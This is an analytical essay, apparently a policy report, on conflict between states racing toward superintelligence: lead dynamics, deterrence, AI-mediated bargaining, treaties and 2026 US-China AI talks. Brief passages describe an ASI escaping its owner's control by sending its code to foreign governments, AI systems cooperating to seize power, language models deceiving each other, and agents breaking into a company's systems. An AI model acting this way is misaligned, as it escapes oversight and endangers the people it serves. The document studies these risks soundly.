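The language of a prompt can change how often an AI model recommends a nuclear launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country with nuclear weapons against one without them. Given the same story and available actions, some models recommended a launch far less often in Japanese than in English.

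Individual models also gave inconsistent answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the possible answers in a different order each time, and all five choices matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An official who consulted one of these models only once during a crisis could not know whether it would give the same advice if asked again.

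## What happens if several states have superintelligence?

If sabotage fails, or nobody attempts it, one state may build artificial superintelligence (ASI) and another may follow. The two would then have to coexist, unless the leader used its time as the only state with ASI to stop its rival for good. The lead it could build in that time depends on how AI improves once AI does most of the research.

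### How long would a lead last?

If a follower reaches each level of AI capability half a year after the leader, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable (the square root of 2). But if better AI speeds up AI research, growth accelerates and the same half-year lag can produce a huge gap in capability. For accelerating growth, the table uses 1/(10 − t) as the leader's capability after t years and 1/(10.5 − t) as the follower's.

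| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio with accelerating growth | Ratio with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 1.4 |

The formula gives the leader infinite capability at year 10, so it must fail before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes an earlier example from 1960, when three researchers fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026, and it also had to fail before that date because a population cannot be infinite.

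In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that each new AI takes time to build, because its makers have to run experiments, train it and sometimes produce new chips. Capability can shoot toward infinity only if this "generation time" keeps shrinking toward zero, which Ord considers very unlikely. Ord finds it plausible that growth will instead accelerate while AI takes over the research, then settle at a steady but much faster pace, and finally level off near some ceiling.

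If AI capability grew rapidly and then levelled off at a ceiling, the leader's advantage would widen, hold steady and then shrink. With capability doubling every month during the fast phase, a half-year lead would make the leader 64 times as capable as the follower. The follower would reach the ceiling half a year after the leader, and the gap would close. But the two states might have different ceilings. Ord mentions limits in chips, algorithms and training data, so a state with poor chips could get stuck below its rival.

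These ratios do not translate directly into military strength, because intelligence has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen at a steady rate while their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. The half-year delay is the same whichever scale is used. Ord also told Wiblin (2026) that self-improving AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though one remains a credible possibility. Without an explosion, leads should look more like today's.

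### Copying, theft and chips

A follower does not have to discover everything for itself. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, examines whether the leader could leave other countries behind economically without attacking anyone. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. By the essay's calculation, a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 percent to about 70 percent.

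The essay's most serious objection to this prospect is that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. A superintelligent system might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would leave the robots in Germany. Washington would have to block much profitable trade to prevent this. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

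A reply in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that spies and gossip work at human speed. If the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, a secret that took a month to leak would be out of date by more than eight years of normal progress. This is a good objection to relying on slow leaks, but it matters less if the follower steals the model itself, because a follower with enough chips could use it to do research just as quickly.

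CNAS advises the United States to prepare for such a theft in case China gets AGI first. A state might even obtain an ASI without stealing it, if the ASI tried to escape its owner's control. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

Shortages of chips and factories would slow the leader as well as the follower. No country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A leader might accept that loss in return for lasting dominance, but it would spend part of its lead rebuilding supply chains.

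### Would the leader strike before a rival caught up?

A leader that expected a rival to build a second ASI could attack to preserve its monopoly. On the path Ord describes, it would be most tempted to attack near the ceiling. While its lead is widening, the leader grows relatively stronger by waiting. Once its own progress slows, the follower gets closer every month, and the leader becomes the declining state in the bargaining model. The follower's nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, unless the leader had found a way to neutralize them.

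*Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a state that is behind but expects to catch up has to trust the leader only until it does. A short lead is therefore easier to get through peacefully, because a government may be willing to rely on a rival's promises for six months even if it would never rely on them permanently.

### Eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight possible worlds after AGI. They drew on existing research and 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and chose scenarios for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood. Several actors compete closely to develop AGI in the first four scenarios, while one actor leads in the rest.

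| Future | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries have AGI, but America and its allies gain most | Defense keeps up with attack, and the allies restrict chips together |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China have roughly equal AGI | AGI is too expensive for most others |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI spreads to many states, companies and groups, and governments lose power | AGI is cheap, and export controls fail |
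| The Corked Bottle | A treaty restricts AGI, but both powers cheat | An accident frightens governments early enough |
| The New '90s | The United States dominates | Rivals stay more than a year behind |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China dominates | AGI helps authoritarian governments more than democracies |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems take power from people | The systems have goals of their own and cooperate |
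| Mushroom Cloud Computing | War stops AGI | China fears permanent decline and acts first |

Pavel and colleagues write about AGI rather than ASI, which could make any of these worlds more extreme. The table also shows that the number of powers to worry about depends heavily on the price of the technology. There may be two if AGI requires huge data centers, and hundreds if it becomes cheap.

CNAS divides the rivalry between the United States and China into four phases, the last beginning when both have AGI. It stresses that a state still has to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and may not always succeed. Two countries with equally good AI could therefore end up with very different amounts of wealth and power because one had better factories or a more capable government. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to be in constant tension, and advises Washington to manage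 both instead of choosing between them.

### Stable deterrence or a permanent arms race

Two states with ASI could settle into a standoff if neither could disarm the other. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the nuclear age also began with one country seeking a monopoly and led to mutual deterrence. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive is strongest when both sides have ASI, because each can design countermeasures as fast as the other designs weapons. Each would also need its AI to survive a surprise attack, since a country that lost its data centers might not be able to keep up.

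*Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues against relying on deterrence to make the AGI race safe. States that believe the winner takes everything may fear losing their sovereignty more than they fear nuclear war. This argument applies best before any state has won. Once two states have ASI, a winner-takes-all outcome is plausible only if one can still pull far ahead.

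That could happen repeatedly while AI is improving quickly. Suppose each country introduces a new system every six months, three months after its rival's, and each system is 100 times as capable as the country's previous one. The lead would then change hands every three months, with each new system ten times as capable as the rival's latest. The leading country would have a brief chance to strike, knowing that its rival would soon have the same chance. If each three-month period carried a 1 percent risk of war, the risk over ten years would be about 33 percent.

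Cold War 2 resembles this arms race. Autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines add to the danger of an accidental clash around Taiwan or in the South China Sea, and neither side feels able to slow down. The standoff would be safer if progress leveled off, because new systems would no longer threaten to upset the balance.

### Spheres of influence

In the same scenario, both powers try to lock other countries into using their AGI. This could create two spheres, each with its own chips, AI systems and allies. The best outcomes in the Intelligence Rising games often included one part of such a division, an agreement that each government could keep its own political system.

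A division would last only if both sides accepted the border and neither depended heavily on something in the other's sphere. Taiwan is a problem because China claims it and its factories supply both sides. Space could be a larger problem, because an agreement that divided only the Earth would leave most of the available resources to fight over. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

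### Agreement or merger

The Corked Bottle shows how a treaty might work badly. After a serious accident, the United States and China agree to restrict AGI and let inspectors monitor their data centers. Inspections are patchy, though, and both countries secretly continue some work. The treaty slows development but does not end their suspicion of each other.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that inspections are difficult because civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

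More radically, the AI systems themselves might merge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that several superintelligent systems might negotiate a shared utility function, a single set of goals that all would pursue. Rivals can gain from this because they usually differ in what they value most. If one country values influence in Asia at 8 and resources in space at 2, and the other values them at 2 and 8, dividing both evenly gives each country 5, while letting each have what it values more gives each 8.

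Two governments could make that trade without merging their systems, but either could later break the deal. A merged system would enforce it, if both governments could confirm which goals the system had and that it would keep them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the choice between one system and many a dilemma, because the behavior of many competing systems is hard to predict, while a single system would have absolute power over humanity, which people would be tempted to abuse.

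### Losing control together

The AGI Coup can happen only if AI systems develop goals that conflict with human interests, people miss or ignore the warning signs, and the systems cooperate with each other well enough to overpower governments. Pavel and colleagues point out that people tend to defer to machines when a decision is urgent or the machine's answer is hard to check. Both conditions would be common in a military rivalry.

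Competition also makes it harder to shut down a suspicious system. A government that switched off its best AI would be defenseless against its rival's, so each might keep running a system it no longer trusted. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that starts with the right goals might lose them if it has to compete with powerful systems that lack them. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If leaders shared that fear, it could give them a reason to cooperate, as in the last version of Root's game.

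### Would superintelligent advisers make war rarer?

Better advice would prevent some wars that begin with overconfidence. Suppose two states are disputing a prize, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If one state thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 60 percent chance, they expect to gain 56 and 48 percent of the prize from fighting. That adds up to more than the whole, so no division can satisfy both. If better forecasts lowered their estimates to 55 and 50 percent, they would expect to gain 44 and 40 percent of the prize, and a deal would be possible.

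OpenAI lists planning, coordination and awareness of what others are doing among the AI abilities that matter most for statecraft. Rendall and colleagues write that AGI might be less affected by the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions, and could help monitor arms control agreements.

Even a superintelligent adviser would depend on the information it had, and rivals would hide the facts that mattered most. A state might enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its military networks, and its AI would then confidently overestimate the state's chances. Two superintelligent advisers with access to different secrets could give estimates as far apart as those of two human generals.

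More information can also hurt the side that has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games a well-informed AI leaves a defender worse off than no AI. For example, suppose a country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which launches a minor attack that does 2 points of damage. If the country's AI can prove its strength, a strong country will reveal it and avoid any attack. The attacker will then infer that a silent country is weak and launch a major attack that does 10 points of damage. The average damage rises from 2 to 5. The country would do better if it could commit in advance to saying nothing.

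Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to use good advice. Rendall and colleagues think weaker states that are losing ground might automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Even an adviser that was always right could not remove the commitment problem, and might recommend an attack because of it.

### Bargaining between AI systems

Superintelligent negotiators might fail to reach a deal for some of the same reasons people do. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence does not automatically bring skill at cooperation. One AI might think an equal split is fair, while another thinks shares should reflect strength. If the first has committed to fight unless it gets at least 50 percent, and the second unless it gets at least 70 percent, they will fight because their demands add up to more than 100 percent.

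However, machines may be able to make more believable promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the simplest example, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then does best by cooperating, because it can no longer gain by cheating. People can seldom make such a promise believable, but a program can let its rival read its code to check the promise.

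*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces this idea to a 2004 paper. In the basic version, a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players use it, neither gains by switching to a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and stop cooperating. But a harmless difference in the code would also end the cooperation. Later work found that results can be unstable even when code is fully visible, and language models in such games have both cooperated and deceived each other.

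A state would also have to confirm that the code it had read was the code its rival was running, including in any hidden data centers. The rival would be reluctant to show its code, since that could reveal how to attack the system. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general form of this barrier to bargaining, which is that nobody can credibly promise not to exploit a secret after learning it.

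AI might get around this because, unlike people, it can forget on command. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests an AI could credibly commit to erasing private information. The United States and China could, for example, build an AI inspector together and send it into each other's data centers. It would report whether the owner had obeyed the rules and then delete everything else it had seen. Each government would have to be sure the other had not hidden a back door in the inspector, which would be hard if one had much better AI than the other.

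The ability to make binding promises also makes threats more credible. A state could program its AI to attack unless a rival surrendered territory, and make the order impossible to cancel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such commitments could enable extortion and leave no way to back out when the stakes are high. If committing first brings an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry and may commit to incompatible demands.

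One proposed remedy is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in the negotiators' instructions that cannot leave any party worse off. Two governments might tell their AIs to bargain exactly as before but, if talks fail, to settle the dispute with a simulated war instead of a real one. This would work only if neither AI became more stubborn when failure became less destructive. The loser would also have to accept the result, and a government that lost its territory in the simulation might prefer to fight a real war.

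### Three or more powers

Two states with superintelligence have one rivalry to manage, but three states have three and five have ten. More developers also mean more chances of an accident. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five.

Alliances would matter more than they would with only two powers. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If growth accelerates with size, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 far behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to exclude anyone. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments made through AI could overcome that fear, so a bloc of democracies might hold together.

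The same reasoning limits what one leading state can do. If the United States had 25 percent of the world economy and the rest of the world had similar AI and traded freely, the others would outgrow it. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. A third power could therefore either stabilize a rivalry by supporting the weaker side or make one side strong enough to dominate.

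If many actors had AGI, as in The Wild Frontier, deterrence would become much less useful. A government would have little to threaten in return against a small group that has an AGI but no territory. In the RAND collection, Fearon considers the spread of weapons of mass destruction to such groups a more serious danger than a war between great powers over AGI.

### States without superintelligence

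A country without ASI could still be safe from invasion if it had nuclear weapons and they still deterred attack. Most countries would have neither ASI nor nuclear weapons, and they could fall much further behind economically. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares Mali with Britain. In 1800 Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, even though the benefits of industrial technology eventually reached the whole world.

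Countries without ASI would have some bargaining power, because those with it would want their factories, workers and raw materials. Forethought expects a single AI supplier to keep most of the gains from this trade, whereas competing suppliers would have to offer better terms. Several ASI powers might therefore be better for everyone else than one, as long as customers could choose between them. If the world divided into spheres of influence, each country would again face a single supplier. CNAS recommends that the United States offer other countries AGI without unnecessary limits on their sovereign choices, which would include the choice to buy some of it from China.

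## What could make such attacks less likely?

A government is less likely to attack a rival's AI if it expects the attack to fail, expects to suffer heavily for it, or thinks it can tolerate the rival's success. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the possible policies this way and calls the three approaches "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

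A simple condition shows how they fit together. It extends one in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which assumes that an attack always works. A threatened state attacks if:

s × p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the rival would otherwise use its AI to dominate the state, V is what the state would then lose, s is the chance that an attack prevents this domination, and c is what the state loses by attacking, including through any retaliation. The table uses V = 100.

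| | s | p | c | s × p × V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 60% | 50% | 20 | 30 | Attack |
| Attack less likely to work | 30% | 50% | 20 | 15 | Peace |
| Heavier retaliation | 60% | 50% | 40 | 30 | Peace |
| Rival more trusted | 60% | 30% | 20 | 18 | Peace |

### Making an attack fail

Mueller lists active defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity as ways to make an attack fail. Their great advantage is that they don't depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise, because they are already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. But the defender bears most of the burden up front, including slower research. An AI program also has many parts, and an attacker can target whichever one the defender has neglected.

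Protection works poorly against attacks that cost the attacker very little. If a cyberattack costs only 1, the first state in the table would try it even with a 3 percent chance of success. Mueller also warns that American AI companies may resist giving up efficiency for resilience, and that the government has limited influence over them. He recommends having experts plan attacks as an enemy would, because the worst weaknesses may not be obvious.

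The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, centers national policy on protection. It draws on the Cold War, when a country that could ride out a nuclear first strike had less reason to fire first. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter the military uses of a rival's AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

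Preparing to counter a rival's AI could make the United States less tempted to attack it. A government that expects to survive falling behind for a while can wait rather than attack. But it would have to prepare for weapons nobody has seen, perhaps with AI worse than the AI that designed them. If superintelligence quickly produced a weapon no defense could stop, resilient data centers would not help much.

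Mueller's first approach is partly to "preempt," or destroy the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. This may protect a country's AI, but it starts the fighting that the other measures are meant to prevent, and Mueller warns that it could lead to a major war.

### Making an attack costly

Threatening retaliation can be cheaper than protecting data centers, because the United States and China already pay for powerful armed forces. Nuclear weapons make even a small chance of retaliation frightening, so both countries probably deter large missile attacks on their data centers. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, since few governments would believe that a rival would risk a major war over a ruined training run.

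Threatening to answer sabotage with sabotage may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might accept the loss of its own weaker AI program to cripple the leader's. Mueller therefore thinks the victim would have to threaten more than damage in kind. Uncertainty about who attacked raises the required punishment further. Suppose sabotage is worth 10 to the attacker, the victim identifies the attacker 40 percent of the time, and it retaliates in half of those cases. The harm from retaliation then has to exceed 50 to deter the attack. The attacker may not believe a threat to do five times as much harm as it hoped to gain.

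Leaders can make threats more believable by committing themselves in public, but this leaves them less free to back down. If they announce a precise red line, a rival also learns how far it can safely go. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a short, deliberately less specific statement for adversaries. Threats of the sanctions and diplomatic penalties it proposes are more believable than threats of missile strikes. But Washington already restricts China's access to chips, and each restriction it imposes for other reasons is one it can no longer threaten to impose.

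Another way to make retaliation more likely is to put data centers near cities, where an attack would kill many people. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead recommend building them far from cities. Using a city's residents to protect a data center would also be hard to defend morally.

Better methods of tracing attackers have fewer drawbacks, because they make punishment more likely without threatening anyone who has not attacked. Mueller considers them clearly desirable.

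### Making an attack unnecessary

Threats may not stop a government that thinks peace will ruin it. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders were desperate. China's leaders might feel as desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The United States would then have to make peace look better, for instance by sharing technology or being more open about its plans.

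Reassuring a rival takes time, because foreign officials tend to notice evidence that confirms their suspicions and to trust actions over words. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue only as long as both sides behave well. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power AGI will bring. The US government could follow this advice, but AI companies have a strong incentive to make dramatic predictions because they attract investors.

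*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use superintelligence to threaten another country's survival. Under their proposal, the United States could keep its lead and compete in other ways. They argue that the promise would serve American interests because even a war the United States won would be extremely damaging.

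They consider four kinds of cost that could make the promise believable. In the table's hypothetical example, domination is worth 50 to an aggressive American government and each cost is 60.

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example | Payoff if it dominates | Payoff if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Lost reputation after a public pledge | −10 | 0 |
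| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research to make AI follow its rules | −10 | −60 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research | −10 | −60 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets in the care of a third party | −10 | 0 |

Sunk and installment costs do not restrain an aggressive government, because it bears them whether or not it tries to dominate, and it still does better by dominating. They also do not reveal its intentions, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war and so would accept at least as high a cost to look harmless. The other two kinds of cost can work, but only if they are greater than the value of domination.

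### If power and intentions change

Patell and Guest's "power shift problem" is that today's penalties may look trivial to a country with superintelligence. If domination were worth 500 instead of 50, the government in the table would choose domination in all four cases. A country that could dominate everyone else would also have less reason to care about its reputation abroad, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

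The "type shift problem" is that a peaceful government may become aggressive, through an election or because power changes its leaders. Suppose domination by the United States would be five times as bad for China as preventing it by force, and an attack would certainly work. China would tolerate up to a 20 percent chance that the United States became aggressive. If each new administration had a 10 percent chance of becoming aggressive, the total risk would be 19 percent after two new administrations and 27 percent after three. China might therefore attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

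A large enough penalty would solve both problems, since it would restrain even an aggressive government, but nobody knows how large it would have to be. Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy could show whether American intentions were changing. The US government could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, require AI developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their models' rules, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action.

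Such laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons that ended within hours might have met neither condition. Some reassurances could also backfire. If the Pentagon promised to use AI-designed weapons only in self-defense, Beijing might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have them.

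### Guarantees that leave no choice

A stronger promise, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", would make domination impossible. For example, the United States might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to design them even if the president asked.

Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. China would also need proof that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems. Even a harmless-looking AI might make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. But if every future system were made to inherit the limits, people might be unable to correct a mistake in the AI's goals.

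Patell and Guest also discuss three more speculative devices:

- **Escrow.** The United States could put many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Both sides would have an incentive to fool the sensors, and the weapons would have to make up much of the American arsenal. A device that disables a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to know where it is.
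- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike by the United States would automatically disable some of its own important assets, such as the power supply to military data centers. False alarms could be disastrous. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2025, which Russia and China refused to recognize.

Patell and Guest accept that no government would agree to such devices today. Their most encouraging point is that China may not need complete reassurance. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would abuse it. Multiplied together, these estimates put the danger at 15 percent. If Beijing considers war worthwhile only above 10 percent, halving the estimated chance of abuse would prevent war by lowering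 the danger to 7.5 percent.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is the resilience of society as a whole as well as data centers. Better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and protection of power and water supplies would help against terrorists and runaway AI as much as against China.

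Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing and manufacturing, so no country would suddenly be able to dominate the rest. The faster progress that METR and OpenAI reported in 2026 makes a slow transition less certain, but turning better AI into power could still take as long as Mazarr expects.

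Promises not to attack would be weak on their own, as Mazarr acknowledges. A country may also find it hard to reassure its rival while making sure it does not fall behind. Both can feel safe if they stay roughly level, but if Washington thinks safety requires a long lead, its investment in AI will frighten Beijing.

### Verified limits on training

An agreement to limit AI could remove the danger itself, because neither country would gain the power that the other feared. This would lower p for both countries in the condition for attack. But Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspections could expose military secrets.

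Limits on computing avoid part of this problem, since inspectors can count operations without knowing what a model is for. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restricts research into more efficient methods. Members would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

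The data center at Horinger could reach the treaty's limit on training in about nine hours, so occasional inspections would be useless there. The treaty would need continuous monitoring, perhaps by devices on the chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that one flexible type of device could take several years to develop. The limit would also be very strict. Colossus 2 could reach it in about 40 minutes, whereas companies train their largest models for weeks or months.

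### Treaties backed by force

MIRI's proposal would let members act against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with armed force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in TIME in March 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike.

Force under such a treaty would differ from a unilateral attack in several ways. The states using it would have accepted the same limits, so they could not take the lead by crippling a competitor. Everyone would know the limits in advance, and inspectors could supply evidence that a country had broken them. A violator would also face many states at once, which should make violations less likely.

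These advantages are greatest against a country without nuclear weapons. If the United States or China broke the treaty, bombing its data centers would be about as dangerous as if there were no treaty. Legal authority would also be a problem, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined it, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution authorizing force. Enforcement against either would therefore depend mainly on sanctions, the supply of chips and that country's own wish to preserve the agreement.

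### US–China talks since May 2026

The two governments have started with a much smaller step. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Malay Mail, 2026). The previous official talks on AI took place in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another round.

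Before that meeting, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the two countries share some dangers despite their rivalry, because people anywhere can misuse a powerful model built in either country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep such models away from non-state groups. This fits Root's game model, in which shared dangers could lead the rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation.

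Bessent was to lead the American side of an AI safety dialogue with China in mid-September, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the dialogue had taken place by the time Xi visited Washington later that month, even though Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

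At that summit the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that they would discuss the channel again at a meeting of Pacific leaders on November 18 and 19. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

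A hotline could prevent a war started by mistake. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain to Beijing what had happened. The investor Stephen Wu points out that a hotline's value depends largely on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The other government may also refuse to answer, as China's defense minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline also cannot reassure a government that correctly believes its rival is about to become much stronger.

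The talks have not removed suspicion. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and they expected tighter American controls anyway. CNAS recommends putting AGI on the agenda of the talks, but in the same report it advises Washington to keep American technology out of China's AI.

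### Would pacing AI calm a rival?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

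Slower American progress should reassure China if China can see it and expects it to last. It would give China more time to adapt, and the United States more time to make concessions before the balance of power shifted. But if Anthropic delays using a model internally, the delay is almost invisible from abroad, and the outside testers would not report to China. Sharing the measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed would help more.

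Companies' arguments for pacing could also alarm a rival. To justify a delay, they have to say that AI may soon improve itself very quickly, which is the prediction most likely to make a preventive attack look urgent. More government control over training could look like the start of a military project, even if its purpose was safety. Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power, although a private company had built it. Amodei also supports strict export controls on chips, so Chinese officials could suspect that the United States wants to slow down only because it can hold China back at the same time.

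A unilateral delay might not last long. If the United States waited three months with each new generation of models and China did not, a seven-month lead would fall to about one month after two generations. China learns from American models, so its progress might slow too, but an American government would worry about losing the lead. Delaying is much more likely to calm both sides if both do it and each can check that the other is doing so.

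### Where the proposals conflict

The steps a country takes to protect itself can make it harder to reassure a rival. Mueller observes that a country cannot be as well protected as possible and also leave itself vulnerable to calm its rival. Sharing technology may build trust, but it also improves the rival's ability to attack. Forces that can retaliate can usually also strike first.

Hardening a data center, for example, could provoke an attack during construction. Suppose moving it underground would reduce an attack's chance of success (s) from 60 to 30 percent, but the rival sees the construction as preparation for a bid for dominance and raises its estimate of that danger (p) from 30 to 60 percent. Once the site is finished, s × p is 18 percent, the same as before. During construction, however, s is still 60 percent and p has already risen to 60 percent, so s × p is 36 percent. With V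 = 100 and c = 20, the rival would attack during construction but not before or after it.

A country could reduce this danger by protecting its data centers before any of them looks close to superintelligence, and by protecting ordinary commercial sites as well as its most advanced project. It could also invite inspectors into the underground site, though the inspectors would learn where its power and cooling were. Dispersing backup copies and improving cybersecurity are less provocative, because companies need both to guard against fires and criminals. Supporters of MAIM would still object to security strong enough to rule out sabotage.
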